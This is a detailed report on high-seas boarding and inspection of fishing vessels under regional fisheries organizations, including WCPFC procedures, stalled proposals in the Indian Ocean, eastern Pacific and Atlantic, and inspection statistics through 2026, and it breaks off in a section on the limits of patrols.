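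Once aboard, the inspectors present their credentials and the rules, as under Article 22, and explain the master's rights, as called for in the questionnaire. The master, or a crew member the master chooses, may accompany them, film the inspection, and have a complaint of harassment written into the report. The inspection must end within four hours unless the inspectors find evidence of a serious violation.

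### What inspectors check on a longliner

About nine in ten vessels that inspectors board are longliners, which fish with a very long line carrying many baited hooks. Inspectors first ask for the vessel's documents, fishing permits, catch logs and plotting charts, and for records of any transshipment, the transfer of fish to another vessel at sea. They compare the vessel's name, markings and call sign with the commission's record, and the fish in the hold with the logbook.

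Much of the rest concerns animals the crew did not mean to catch. Inspectors ask to see line cutters and de-hookers, the tools for releasing turtles and other animals. They look at how the crew has stored sharks and their fins. They also check the gear that protects seabirds, which can drown after seizing a baited hook near the surface. This gear includes the tori line, a line with streamers towed above the hooks to frighten birds away, and weights close to each hook, which sink the bait faster. A vessel may also protect seabirds by setting its hooks at night, so inspectors compare the times in the log with nautical dawn and dusk at the vessel's position.

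If inspectors board a longliner while it is hauling in its catch, they may find the tori line stowed in a locker. They can check whether the line meets the specification, but they have to rely on the log or the crew's account to judge whether the crew uses it.

### The report and the case file

Before leaving, the inspectors give the master an interim report, which includes any objection the master wants to record. The inspecting member must send the full report to the flag state and the commission within three full working days. If it cannot, it must say when the report will arrive. The report must identify each suspected violation and the evidence for it.

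For each alleged violation, the inspecting member also enters the exact measure and paragraph. The reporting system then automatically opens a draft case file, according to another WCPFC help page, and has a box to tick if the violation is serious. A vessel with a short tori line, an incomplete logbook and a hidden call sign would produce three case files from one boarding. Before March 2022, each boarding produced only one file, however many violations it contained, so a raw count of case files spanning that date exaggerates any growth in violations.

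A case file is a request for the flag state to investigate under Article 25(2) of the convention. The inspecting member, the flag member, and any coastal state or observer programme with an interest in the case can see its documents. Other members cannot, so it is hard for them to judge whether the flag state took the evidence seriously. Members may still report boardings by e-mail, and the commission's staff then enter them by hand. The automatic alerts depend on each government keeping its contact details up to date. In 2026 WCPFC reminded members to do this.

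### When a violation is serious

The commission's list of serious violations largely matches Article 21(11) of the Fish Stocks Agreement. It adds some offences, including refusing a boarding; assaulting, intimidating, sexually harassing or obstructing an inspector; and deliberately disabling the satellite tracking system.

The list is, however, less strict than the Agreement on catches. Under Article 21, failing to keep accurate catch records is a serious violation, while the commission's measure requires only that the records be "sufficient". Fishing over a quota counts as serious only if the violation is "significant". Careless record-keeping is therefore less likely to trigger the procedure for serious cases in the Pacific than under the default rules, although nobody has defined how many unrecorded tonnes are significant.

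If inspectors see signs of a serious violation, the four-hour limit no longer applies and the inspecting member must notify the flag state immediately, both directly and through the commission. As under Article 21, the flag state then has three full working days to take on the investigation or authorise the inspecting member to complete it. For any other alleged violation, the inspecting member refers its evidence to the flag state, and the measure sets no deadline for a response.

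The measure does not say what happens if the flag state has not replied after three days. If both states have joined the Fish Stocks Agreement, the inspecting state could argue that Article 21(8) still applies between them, so its inspectors may stay aboard and take the vessel to port. The argument has some force, because the Agreement lets regional organizations write their own boarding procedures but expects these to be consistent with Article 21. It would fail against a Chinese vessel, because China has accepted the commission's rules but not the Agreement. The inspectors would have to leave with their evidence, and their government would have to raise the matter at the commission.

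### Refusal, force and disagreements

A master who refuses a boarding must give a reason, which the inspecting member immediately passes on to the flag state and the commission. The flag state then has the same duties as under Article 22(4), including ordering the master to submit and calling the vessel back to port, and must also report its action to the commission. Neither the Agreement nor the measure covers a flag state that fails to order the master to submit.

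The rule on force also repeats Article 22, including the ambiguous "and" between safety and obstruction. The rule on liability repeats Article 21(18). The measure adds a duty to report any use of force immediately to the flag state and the commission.

Members that disagree over a boarding must first consult each other. If that fails, the commission's compliance committee can appoint a panel of five representatives acceptable to both sides, but the panel's findings are not binding. Either side can still use the convention's formal dispute procedures.

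Vessels from outside the commission have more protection from boarding. Patrol ships must look out for them and report them, but inspectors may board only if the master or the flag state agrees.

### The voluntary guides

The measure directs inspectors to document their evidence clearly, but it doesn't explain how to identify a fillet or weigh a hold full of frozen tuna. Each inspecting member developed its own methods, so a flag state that received reports from several members might find that they had measured the same thing differently. In December 2024 the commission asked Australia to lead work on common guides, and it adopted five a year later. The guides draw on members' existing methods and set minimum standards, which members may exceed or choose not to follow. Terms circulated in February 2025 also required that the guides not discriminate against members that conduct inspections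 (WCPFC, 2025).

The guide on DNA testing addresses mistakes over species. Small bigeye and yellowfin tuna look alike, as do Pacific and southern bluefin, and processing may remove the features that distinguish them. Inspectors should take at least two and ideally three tissue samples from the same fish, preferably from the tail or another part of little value. One sample is for the inspecting member, one is for the flag state if it asks, and the third is a backup in case their results conflict. An inspector signs the seal, as does the master or a crew member the master designates. An accredited laboratory analyzes the samples, and the inspecting member should forward the results within five business days of receiving them. Rapid tests on board are for screening only. Since the samples first have to reach port, the species may remain uncertain long after the boarding report is due.

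Weight estimation is where inspectors have most room to disagree. Few can unload and weigh a whole catch at sea, so the guide describes how to estimate it from a small sample, from a count of the fish or from the volume they fill. Its example of the volume method is a hold of 160 cubic metres, 70 per cent full of gutted bigeye:

160 m³ × 0.70 × 1,064 kg/m³ × 0.51 × 1.29 ≈ 78,400 kg

The third number is the density of bigeye. The fourth allows for the gaps between frozen fish, and the last converts gutted fish back to live weight. The guide gives stacking factors from 0.45 for loosely packed fish to 0.54 for tightly packed ones, so estimates for the same hold range from 69 to 83 tonnes. The estimate also depends on the species. The guide's conversion factor for gutted yellowfin is only 1.10, which alone would lower the estimate by about 15 per cent. A logbook figure of 75 tonnes would therefore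 be consistent with the estimate, but a figure of 40 would need explaining. The guide treats the result as a first estimate, and recommends a port inspection or an enquiry by the flag state if the gap is significant. It also cautions that the conversion may not suit fresh fish on tuna longliners.

Under the guide on tool calibration, an independent accredited body should certify tape measures and scales, and inspectors should test them from time to time. The flag state may ask for the certificates. Calibration matters because an owner accused of using a tori line two metres too short would naturally begin by questioning the tape measure's accuracy.

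Under the guide on bycatch gear, inspectors measure a tori line much longer than the deck by laying it back and forth, so that ten lengths of 15 metres make 150 metres, and adding whatever remains. They also measure the spacing and length of the streamers, and the distance from each weight to the hook. The fifth guide covers collecting and sharing photographs and video. The other four depend on it, as each instructs inspectors to photograph or film their work.

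Common methods should make members' evidence easier to compare, which matters because inspecting members report alleged violations at very different rates. But a flag state cannot insist that inspectors follow a voluntary guide, so it can only argue that evidence gathered in other ways deserves less weight.

In 2026 the working group was updating the bycatch guide to match new seabird rules and writing another on crew labour standards. The Fish Stocks Agreement gives inspectors no power to enforce labour law, but the commission adopted its labour standards as a conservation and management measure, and its inspectors may check compliance with any such measure in force. The group was due to bring its drafts to the commission's meeting in Port Vila, Vanuatu, which closed in early December 2026. According to *WCPFC23 closes with progress on bigeye tuna and interim arrangements* (2026), a report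 by the Pacific Islands News Association (PINA), the main decisions there were a target level for bigeye tuna and an interim arrangement for South Pacific albacore.

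## Which other regions allow mutual boarding, and why do some tuna commissions still have no scheme?

Six other regional fisheries organizations let members board one another's vessels on the high seas: two in the North Atlantic, two in the Pacific, one in the Antarctic and one in the southern Indian Ocean. They mostly manage fish other than tuna. Among the large tuna commissions, only the one for the western and central Pacific had a general scheme at the start of 2026. The Atlantic commission allowed boarding in two fisheries, and the Indian Ocean and eastern Pacific commissions had no scheme. Some members doubt that a commission may authorise boarding unless its founding treaty provides for it. Others worry that the few states with long-range patrol ships would do all the inspecting.

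### The Atlantic schemes before 1995

States were boarding one another's fishing vessels by agreement well before the Fish Stocks Agreement. NAFO's predecessor in the northwest Atlantic and an older northeast Atlantic commission ran joint inspection schemes by the early 1970s. The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) followed with a Scheme of Joint International Inspection in 1975. NAFO carried on its predecessor's practice.

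The next scheme was in the Antarctic, where the Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR) manages krill and toothfish. Article XXIV of its 1980 convention provides for inspection, and its members set up a System of Inspection in the late 1980s. None of these early schemes needed a global treaty. Each applied among a fairly small group of states that had agreed to it for one region, and left prosecution to the flag state. Article 21 kept that division of work and extended it to flag states outside the group.

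### The six schemes today

*High Seas Boarding and Inspection Schemes*, a brief that campaign groups filed with ICCAT in November 2024, lists all six schemes and gives a year for each, but some of those years are the dates of later texts rather than of the original schemes. The brief dates NAFO's scheme to 1998, although NAFO members were boarding one another's vessels before the *Estai* affair. It dates the scheme of the North East Atlantic Fisheries Commission (NEAFC) to 2019, although a 1999 European Union regulation already applied NEAFC inspection rules to EU vessels. The table below gives the earlier dates.

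| Organization | Typical catch | Mutual boarding since | Present rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAFO (northwest Atlantic) | Greenland halibut, redfish, cod | Before 1995 | A chapter on joint inspection, with boarding procedures since 2012 |
| NEAFC (northeast Atlantic) | Mackerel, herring, blue whiting | 1999 or earlier | A chapter on inspections at sea within a wider control scheme |
| CCAMLR (Antarctic) | Krill, toothfish | Late 1980s | System of Inspection under Article XXIV of the convention |
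| South Pacific Regional Fisheries Management Organisation (SPRFMO) | Jack mackerel, squid | 2015 or earlier | Its own procedure since 2023, with a narrower rule on force |
| North Pacific Fisheries Commission (NPFC) | Saury, mackerel, squid | 2017 | Repeats Article 22's rule on force |
| Southern Indian Ocean Fisheries Agreement (SIOFA) | Deep-sea fish | 2019 | Repeats Article 22's rule on force |

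The last three organizations in the table come from treaties that states negotiated after 1995, when boarding was already a standard part of fisheries treaties. The Atlantic, Indian Ocean and eastern Pacific tuna commissions have older origins, and their members have had to add boarding to arrangements that had worked without it.

The typical scheme described in the brief is much like the Pacific one. It has a register of patrol ships, and refusing an inspection usually counts as a serious violation, though the consequences vary between organizations.

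The schemes differ most clearly on the use of force. The North Pacific and southern Indian Ocean schemes copy the ambiguous sentence in Article 22. The stricter South Pacific text of 2023 lets inspectors use force only if they are in danger, or if the master or crew obstruct them by threatening violence, and only as far as necessary to stop the threat.

The South Pacific wording closely resembles the statement China made when it signed the Fish Stocks Agreement in 1996, including the condition that the inspectors' authorisation has been duly verified. It is slightly looser, because it requires either danger or violent obstruction, while China's statement required both. Neither text allows force against a master who obstructs the inspectors peacefully. China belongs to the South Pacific organization and has a large squid fleet there. The regional rule now contains much of China's preferred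 reading, whoever drafted it.

### Have states used the default rule?

The South Pacific is also the best example of the default rule, which lets members board under Articles 21 and 22 where a region has no procedure of its own. *High Seas Boarding and Inspection Schemes* reports that SPRFMO's earlier measure, from 2015, explicitly based its procedures on those two articles. The treaty rules then applied for eight years, until the members agreed on their own procedures. This was not quite the default described in Article 21(3), because the members had adopted the articles through an SPRFMO measure, which can also bind members that have not joined the Agreement.

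In the Indian Ocean and the eastern Pacific, members that have joined the Agreement could in principle already board one another's vessels. The campaign groups describe such boardings as a last resort after all efforts to establish a scheme have failed, although Article 21(3) contains no such condition. The European Union seems to share the groups' caution. The memorandum attached to its latest Indian Ocean proposal recounts the history of the idea since 2014 but mentions no boardings on this basis.

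States have good reasons not to board vessels under the default. It would not reach Chinese vessels in either ocean, Mexican vessels in the eastern Pacific or Malaysian vessels in the Indian Ocean, because none of these states has joined the Agreement. Inspectors would therefore concentrate on the fleets of governments that had accepted the most obligations and leave their competitors alone. A government trying to persuade others to adopt a scheme might also hurt its chances by boarding their vessels first.

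### The Indian Ocean and the question of legal power

The Indian Ocean Tuna Commission (IOTC) has discussed boarding since 2014, when it created a working group. The group presented a draft to the compliance committee in 2016. The European Union then submitted a proposal at four successive annual sessions and tried again at the fifth, in the Maldives in May 2026. France (for its overseas territories), India and the United Kingdom co-sponsored the revised text, *On a High Seas Boarding and Inspection Scheme* (IOTC, 2026).

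The sponsors modelled the text on the SIOFA scheme, which already covers other fisheries in part of the same ocean. Full members could inspect the vessels of members and of the two cooperating non-members, Liberia and Panama. "Vessel" includes ships that carry fish or supply the fleet, so inspectors could board a refrigerated carrier as well as a longliner. If a master refused boarding, the flag state would have the same duties as under Article 22(4).

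Several provisions seem designed to reassure states that expect their vessels to be boarded. Inspectors would choose vessels through a risk assessment, work from a public checklist and carry any weapons "in a non-aggressive posture". Members could also take account of a flag state's own high-seas patrols, particularly for small boats that stray over the 200-mile line from neighbouring waters. This would suit a coastal state such as India, whose many small vessels would otherwise be easy targets for a patrol ship.

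The *Report of the 30th Session of the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission* (2026) records strong support from several members for a proposed boarding scheme but "differing views on the legal basis", and the commission deferred the proposal. The sponsors rely on Article X(3) of the commission's founding agreement, which obliges members to cooperate in setting up a system to review how they apply the rules, using effective tools to monitor fishing. That clause does not mention boarding, whereas the western and central Pacific convention has an article requiring members to establish boarding procedures.

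The difference matters because Article 92 of the Law of the Sea Convention allows exceptions to flag-state jurisdiction only where a treaty expressly makes them. If a general clause on monitoring is enough, almost any fisheries treaty authorises boarding, and many governments joined one without realising that it did. The sponsors can reply that a flag state has always been free to consent to a boarding, and that a member consents by accepting a binding resolution. This is a reasonable answer for members that vote in favour, but a weaker one for a member that loses the vote, even though that member may lodge an objection to the resolution.

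The right to object may also explain why the sponsors have not pushed for a vote. The commission does not need unanimity, and at the same session it adopted new yellowfin tuna limits by 21 votes to 1, with 4 abstentions. But if the states with the largest fleets objected to a boarding scheme, inspectors could again board only the vessels of states that accepted it. The European Union said at the session that it would keep looking for a solution acceptable to everyone.

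A scheme would leave other gaps even if all 29 members accepted it. Taiwan has a fleet in the Indian Ocean, but it is neither a member nor a cooperating non-member of the commission, and the proposal has no equivalent of the Pacific clause on fishing entities. According to IOTC, its secretariat produced no party-by-party compliance report for the 2026 meetings because of a chronic staff shortage in the compliance section. The proposal would have the same secretariat keep a register of patrol ships, issue pennants, write a questionnaire in several languages and receive reports of violations.

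### The eastern Pacific and China's objection

The Inter-American Tropical Tuna Commission (IATTC) manages tuna from the American coast to the middle of the Pacific. At its September 2025 annual meeting in Panama City, it considered a boarding proposal from the United States, which France co-sponsored for its overseas territories. The proposal, IATTC's *Resolution on Boarding and Inspection Procedures* (2025), follows the western and central Pacific measure almost paragraph by paragraph, including the four-hour limit on inspections and the clause on fishing entities. One addition would make it a serious violation to set fishing gear within a nautical mile of a data buoy.

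The United States argued that members needed a "level playing field" and consistent rules across the Pacific. The eastern Pacific commission's area overlaps those of three organizations with schemes (WCPFC, NPFC and SPRFMO). Inspectors may therefore board a squid vessel under South Pacific rules but have no regional scheme for boarding a tuna longliner working nearby.

The proposal's preamble cites the eastern Pacific convention's provisions on monitoring and a voluntary UN plan against illegal fishing. It does not cite the 1995 Fish Stocks Agreement, perhaps because several members have never joined it. According to IATTC's *Minutes of the Meeting* (2025), China's delegation still objected in a statement that the proposal fell under the Agreement, to which China is not a party, and contravened flag states' exclusive jurisdiction. The proposal needed consensus and did not get it, "primarily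 due to opposition from China".

This position can be reconciled with China's acceptance of boarding in the western and central Pacific, because China joined a convention there that expressly provides for it. The United States pointed to no such article in the eastern Pacific convention. China's second argument, that the flag state has exclusive jurisdiction, entitles China to refuse the scheme but does not show that the scheme would be unlawful if China agreed to it. A flag state may consent to an exception, and a resolution adopted by consensus would have had China's agreement. The argument would make the scheme unlawful only if that consent had to be recorded in a treaty rather than in a commission's resolution.

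Members that reject boarding could reasonably argue that much of the catch is already checked in other ways. Purse seiners, which surround whole schools of tuna with a net, took 86 per cent of the catch in 2024, and an established programme places observers on them. Longliners took only 9 per cent, but the other checks on them are much weaker. At the same meeting, a European Union proposal to amend the rules on longline observers also failed. The commission had adopted interim standards for cameras in 2024, but a working group reported that nobody had voluntarily submitted any camera data. A boarding scheme would probably be used mainly on longliners, as in the western and central Pacific.

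It is not clear whether the commission took up the proposal again at its 2026 meeting.

### The Atlantic: who would do the inspecting?

ICCAT has the strongest legal basis of the three. Article IX(3) of its convention provides for a system of international enforcement, and the commission already allows boarding in the bluefin tuna fishery in the eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean and the swordfish fishery in the Mediterranean. In 2025 the members strengthened both schemes. A measure listed by ICCAT, due to take effect in June 2026 if nobody objected, added reporting on how members respond to inspection findings.

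Extending boarding to the whole Atlantic has still proved difficult. The 1975 scheme formally remains in place, but drafts tabled in 2022 and 2023 were for one that would meet "current international standards" and cover every ICCAT fishery. Canada and the European Union set the two drafts side by side in ICCAT's *Working document on a high seas boarding and inspection scheme* (2025), with a column on the points members had yet to settle. The arguments are less about legal power than about how a scheme would work, so this document is the most useful record of the concerns of governments that might otherwise agree.

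Some members asked what kind of patrol ships would be used, which may belong to a coastguard or a fisheries agency depending on the country. Canada and the Union replied that every inspecting member would have to register its ships, train its inspectors and keep them under its control. Others feared that inspectors and the vessel's master would not share a language. The paper cites the questionnaire that inspectors use in the western and central Pacific, and suggests interpreters or translation software. Several members wanted the scheme to cover vessels from outside ICCAT that they suspected of illegal fishing. The sponsors were more cautious about this, because other organizations do not normally do it and it might be unlawful. Under their draft, the patrol ship would report such a vessel and ask its flag state for permission to board.

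Canada and the Union were less convincing in their reply to members who worried that crews might feel threatened or that a misunderstanding might lead to an incident. They said a vessel could refuse a boarding if it gave a legitimate reason. But their own draft requires the flag state to order the master to submit unless safety at sea justifies a delay, and it lists failure to submit as a serious violation.

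In other respects the Atlantic draft is more lenient toward the flag state than Article 21. The table compares it with the treaty's rules and with the Pacific text, which is in force in the western Pacific and the United States proposed for the east.

| | Articles 21 and 22 | Pacific text | Atlantic draft of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may inspect | Members that have joined the Agreement | Members that register their ships and inspectors | Members that give 30 days' notice and register |
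| Flag state's response to a serious violation | Within three working days | Within three full working days | Acknowledge without delay and stop the vessel fishing |
| If the flag state does not act | Inspectors may stay aboard and bring the vessel to port | No consequence stated | Inspecting state reports the failure, and the flag state must explain it in writing |
| If the master still refuses after an order to submit | Flag state suspends the vessel's authorisation and recalls it | Same | Flag state demands a reason and, "where appropriate", stops the vessel fishing or orders it to port |

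The requirement to stop fishing after a serious violation is tougher than anything in the Pacific text. It would cost the owner money from the first day, and the vessel could not resume fishing until the flag state was satisfied that the violation would not continue. But the flag state still has to give the order, and if it does nothing, the only result under the draft is a letter of explanation. As in the Pacific, an inspecting state could try to rely on Article 21(8) instead if it and the flag state have both joined the Agreement.

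The draft would also let two members exempt each other's vessels by agreeing to do so and notifying the secretariat. The 2022 version let any two members suspend the scheme between themselves while they were still negotiating such an agreement. Because both sides must consent, two fishing states could use this clause to avoid inspecting each other's vessels, but a flag state could not use it to stop an unwilling inspecting state from boarding.

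In 2025 ICCAT members broadly supported resuming talks on a boarding scheme, and Canada and the European Union aimed for adoption at the annual meeting in November 2026. Shortly before that meeting, Oceana, The Pew Charitable Trusts and WWF welcomed the year's progress on a draft proposal and urged members to adopt it in their *Call for the ICCAT to support stronger transparency and anti-IUU measures* (2026). The European Commission's *EU secures landmark ICCAT agreement to end shark finning* (2026) presents a deal on sharks as the breakthrough of the meeting, held in Vilamoura, Portugal. It is unclear whether members also adopted a boarding scheme.

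### Equal treatment and unequal fleets

Supporters in all three oceans make much the same case. They argue that captains have more reason to keep honest logbooks if they might be inspected on the high seas, and that those who obey the rules should not have to compete with others who ignore them. The first argument is plausible, but *High Seas Boarding and Inspection Schemes* asserts it without comparing violations before and after any scheme began. The second is stronger, because most flag states inspect their own vessels to some degree, but without mutual boarding their competitors have to take the results on trust.

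Opponents also argue that boarding schemes are unequal in practice. A scheme may give every member the same right to board, but that right is of little use to a government without a ship that can stay at sea for weeks. In the western and central Pacific, for example, the United States and Australia own more than half of the registered patrol ships. For a small fishing state, joining such a scheme therefore mostly means letting larger states inspect its vessels.

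Campaign groups concede that only some countries may have the ships to carry out inspections. They propose putting one member's inspectors on another member's patrol ship, an arrangement that the Atlantic, Indian Ocean and eastern Pacific proposals all include in some form. Canada and the European Union have also suggested a joint operational plan for the Atlantic, so that members without ships could help to organise inspections. Oceana, The Pew Charitable Trusts and WWF would go further and make multinational teams the norm.

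Mixed teams would answer part of the objection. A Ghanaian or Brazilian inspector on a European ship could see how the team treats the fishing crew, add to the evidence and learn the work. A flag state would also find it harder to dismiss the report as one rival's hostility. But the state that owns the ship would still pay for the voyage and probably have most of the say over where it patrolled, which largely determines whose vessels the team can board. The Atlantic draft only encourages members to make such arrangements, so a member with a ship could decline.

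## How often are vessels inspected, and by whom?

The regional organizations for the western and central Pacific, the North Pacific, the northwest Atlantic and the Antarctic reported a total of about 340 inspections at sea in their latest annual figures. Inspectors board about one in 25 tuna vessels a year in the western and central Pacific, while a vessel fishing off Newfoundland can expect about three inspections a year. A few governments carry out most inspections, and in the Pacific they mostly board Chinese and Taiwanese vessels.

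### Boardings, reports and vessels

The published totals mix counts of boardings with counts of vessels inspected. A patrol ship that boards the same longliner in May and again in August has made two boardings but inspected one vessel. The totals may also count radio interrogations as inspections.

WCPFC's headline total for the western and central Pacific in 2025 is 134 inspections, but its breakdown by inspecting member and flag adds up to 102, and it counts only 99 different vessels. It warns that the 2025 numbers are incomplete and that some events were only interrogations. It does not reconcile the totals, so officers may have boarded vessels far fewer than 134 times. The commission's online dashboard, WCPFC's *Annual Report on High Seas Boarding and Inspections* (2026), also shows 461 inspections over five years, while the yearly counts of inspected vessels add up to 426.

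The number of vessels inspected is a better measure of coverage than the number of inspections, because inspecting the same longliner twice doesn't reach another vessel. The number of inspections better reflects how much work the patrols did. Both counts can change for a year or more after the season ends because governments file reports late. At a committee meeting in May 2026, the European Union complained that some inspection reports had appeared on NAFO's website almost a year after the inspection (NAFO, 2026).

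### The western and central Pacific

Inspections in the western and central Pacific increased over the scheme's first decade, reaching 169 in 2018 and 157 in 2019. The pandemic cut them to 36 in 2020, about 22 per cent of the average for the previous two years. (WCPFC's report gives 0.21 per cent, evidently an error.) There were 134 inspections in 2025, about four fifths of the 2018–2019 average.

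Calculating coverage also requires the number of vessels fishing, which WCPFC lists by flag, most recently for 2024. Inspectors reached 84 of 2,098 vessels that year, or 4 per cent, compared with 4.6 per cent in 2022 and 4.3 per cent in 2023. The table shows the largest fleets and two smaller ones that inspectors visited.

| Flag | Vessels that fished, 2024 | Vessels inspected, 2024 | Share inspected, 2024 | Vessels inspected, 2025 |
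|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Taipei | 498 | 35 | 7.0% | 38 |
| Japan | 381 | 1 | 0.3% | 13 |
| China | 358 | 33 | 9.2% | 29 |
| Philippines | 255 | 6 | 2.4% | 0 |
| United States | 159 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| South Korea | 146 | 2 | 1.4% | 12 |
| Vanuatu | 56 | 4 | 7.1% | 3 |
| Spain | 12 | 3 | 25.0% | 1 |
| All flags | 2,098 | 84 | 4.0% | 99 |

If inspectors chose vessels at random, a 4 per cent annual rate would mean one inspection every 25 years for the average vessel. The interval would be about 11 years for a Chinese vessel and nearly 400 years for a Japanese one, but a single year's data is a poor guide when the counts are small. In 2025 inspectors checked 13 Japanese vessels, compared with one in the year used here, and 12 South Korean vessels, compared with two.

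Geography probably explains part of the spread. France's inspecting authorities, for example, are based in French Polynesia and New Caledonia, so they are unlikely to meet a vessel that fishes close to Japan. The 4 per cent figure may understate the chance of inspection for vessels that spend most of the year on the high seas. The commission's area includes coastal states' own zones, where the boarding scheme does not apply, and the fleet figures do not separate out vessels that stayed inside those zones.

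### The North Pacific

The North Pacific scheme is younger, and its inspection numbers have been more erratic. NPFC (2026) reports one inspection in 2018, 36 in 2019, three in 2020, 36 in 2021, nine in 2022, 24 in 2023, 53 in 2024 and 66 in 2025. Much of the early variation came from the United States, which made 33 of the 36 inspections in 2019 and 32 of the 36 in 2021, but none in 2022, 2023 or 2025. More countries contributed to the recent growth. Canada, China and Japan have inspected vessels every year since 2023, and South Korea and Russia joined them in 2025.

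According to NPFC, inspectors reached "almost 11%" of active vessels in 2025. But its own table lists 66 inspections and 386 active vessels, which gives about 17 per cent, even after allowing for the two vessels that inspectors visited twice. An 11 per cent rate would require a fleet of about 600, so the commission may have used a different vessel count, but it doesn't explain the figure. The 17 per cent figure is easier to defend because NPFC published both numbers behind it.

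Inspections can also be compared with days fished, which is arguably fairer because a vessel that fishes for six months has more opportunity to break the rules than one that fishes for a week. The fleet fished for 39,772 days in 2025, or about 600 days for each inspection.

### The Atlantic and the Antarctic

Coverage is far higher in the northwest Atlantic, where the fleet is small and the grounds are close to Canada. NAFO's *Annual Fisheries and Compliance Review 2025* (2025) records 115 inspections at sea in 2024, in a fishery of 38 vessels that made 83 trips and fished for 3,463 days. That is one inspection for every 30 days of fishing, about 20 times the North Pacific rate. The 2020 figures in the review's table of inspections add up to 47, so the number more than doubled in four years.

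Inspectors in the Antarctic work mostly in port. CCAMLR's *Report of the Standing Committee on Implementation and Compliance (SCIC-2025)* (2025) records 124 inspections in port and 24 at sea in the 2024/25 season. Chile made 11 of the inspections at sea, including ten of foreign vessels during a single deployment in April and May. The fleet is also small here. Around 11 krill vessels worked in the Atlantic sector of the Southern Ocean in the 2026 season, according to The Fish Site, and New Zealand's aircraft observed 13 vessels in the Ross Sea region in 2024/25. Those two groups total about 24 vessels, and toothfish vessels also work elsewhere in the Antarctic, so the 24 inspections at sea average at most about one per vessel.

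It is unclear how many boardings now take place in the northeast Atlantic. In *North-East Atlantic fisheries face significant challenges in conservation and control* (2024), the European Commission expressed concern that, for the first time in NEAFC's history, its members had no compliance report at their 2024 meeting.

| Organization and period | Inspections at sea | Active fleet | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
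| WCPFC, 2024 | 84 vessels | 2,098 vessels | 4% of vessels |
| NPFC, 2025 | 66 inspections of 64 vessels | 386 vessels, 39,772 fishing days | About 17% of vessels; one inspection per 600 fishing days |
| NAFO, 2024 | 115 inspections | 38 vessels, 3,463 fishing days | About three inspections per vessel; one per 30 fishing days |
| CCAMLR, 2024/25 | 24 inspections | Roughly 25 vessels or more | At most about one inspection per vessel |

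### Who boards whom

WCPFC members share inspections very unevenly. Nine members made all 1,510 boardings that WCPFC breaks down by member for the period from 2008 to early 2026. The United States made 606 and France 516, together about three quarters of the total. New Zealand made 173, Australia 77, Canada 66, the Cook Islands 35, Japan 20, South Korea 14 and Taiwan three. The other eight members registered to inspect made none.

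The boarded vessels were just as concentrated among a few flag states. Inspectors boarded Taiwanese vessels 653 times and Chinese vessels 462 times, together 74 per cent of the total. They boarded United States vessels three times. The totals include no boardings of French, Australian, Canadian or New Zealand vessels, but these countries have few vessels that inspectors could board. WCPFC's fleet figures for 2024 list eight Australian vessels, two from New Zealand and none from France or Canada.

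This explanation fits the United States less well, because its 159 vessels made up almost 8 per cent of the fleet in 2024. American patrols may be part of the reason, since the scheme gives priority to inspecting vessels whose own government sends no patrol ships. An inspection also requires a government willing to carry it out, and the other governments that do most of the boarding are close partners of the United States. Whatever the cause, a Taiwanese owner could fairly say that the scheme's rules are mutual but most inspections go in one direction.

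Inspecting states are more varied in the North Pacific. Canada made 23 of the 66 inspections in 2025, Japan 15, Russia 13, China ten and South Korea five. All of these except Canada also had fishing vessels there that others could board. In nine of the 66 inspections, including six of China's ten, members inspected their own vessels, which they can do without an international scheme. The other 57 were inspections of foreign vessels. China has begun to inspect foreign vessels here, which it has not done in the western and central Pacific.

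Chinese vessels received 53 of the 66 inspections, or 80 per cent, in line with their 81 per cent share of fishing days. Comparing inspections with vessel numbers instead would suggest discrimination, because China had only 46 per cent of the active fleet. Japan and Taiwan received fewer inspections relative to their fishing. Their fleets each fished for more than 3,000 days and received three and two inspections respectively, while Vanuatu's four vessels received three inspections for 203 days of fishing.

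Canada and the European Union, the opponents in the *Estai* affair, now do nearly all the inspecting in the northwest Atlantic. In 2024 Canada made 70 of the 115 inspections, the Union 40 and the United States five. Canadian officers boarded EU vessels 53 times. EU officers had little to inspect in return, because Canada's fleet made only five of the 83 trips. They boarded no Canadian vessels, compared with nine boardings over the previous four years. The Union also boarded its own members' vessels 23 times. NAFO counts those inspections as internal, although they may have involved, say, a Spanish inspector on a Portuguese trawler.

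The three inspecting parties inspected Russian vessels 13 times in 2024, while all three had sanctions on Russia over the war in Ukraine. Routine boarding can apparently continue despite very bad relations between governments, at least in a fishery where members have practised it for decades.

### A patrol in 2026

Operation North Pacific Guard is the best-documented recent example of how governments produce inspection figures. National Fisherman's *Shark finning, endangered species found in high seas boardings* describes it as an annual multinational patrol that grew out of efforts to enforce a 1991 UN moratorium on large driftnets. Canada's main contribution in 2026 was the coastguard ship *Sir Wilfrid Laurier*, a light icebreaker. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Canada launches mission to combat illegal, unreported and unregulated fishing* (2026) announced the mission in June as a two-month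 patrol planned to cover more than 15,000 kilometres, Canada's fourth in four years. Canadian fishery officers led the team, and officers from the United States and Japan sailed with them.

The ship covered more than 23,000 kilometres. According to the Canadian statement carried in ECO Magazine's *Operation North Pacific Guard Uncovers Dozens of IUU Fishing Violations*, its team monitored several hundred fishing vessels, inspected 30 and dealt with more than 500 crew members. The 30 inspections were twice the 15 that Victoria Buzz's *Victoria-based ship finds illegally harvested shark fins* reports for the 2024 patrol. Daily Canadian-led flights from Hokkaido, with Japanese and South Korean officers on board, also checked 344 fishing vessels from the air.

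The US coastguard cutter *Midgett* made eight boardings in 25 days, according to the coastguard release *U.S. Coast Guard, Canadian forces, and international partners conclude Operation North Pacific* (Seapower, 2026). Together the two ships made 38 inspections, equal to less than 3 per cent of the more than 1,300 vessels that are registered to fish on the high seas in the region, according to National Fisherman. However, Japan also ran its own patrol, with a Canadian officer aboard, and other governments may have done so too.

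This operation's inspections are easy to count twice. The US fisheries agency, NOAA, reported that its officers had conducted "dozens of boardings", but they did so aboard the *Sir Wilfrid Laurier*, so these are the Canadian ship's inspections, not additional ones. The operation also covers the areas of three organizations (one for tuna, one for squid and similar species, and one for salmon), so the 30 inspections will presumably appear in more than one organization's annual report. Mixed teams also make it harder to say which party carried out an inspection. In May 2026 Canada proposed that NAFO formally recognise joint inspections, and the European Union asked what would happen if three parties had inspectors on one vessel (NAFO's meeting report records no answer).

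### Why there are not more inspections

Distance is the most obvious limit on how often vessels are inspected. The *Sir Wilfrid Laurier* travelled about 770 kilometres per inspection. After finding a fishing vessel, the patrol ship's officers have to board it from a small boat and spend several hours there.

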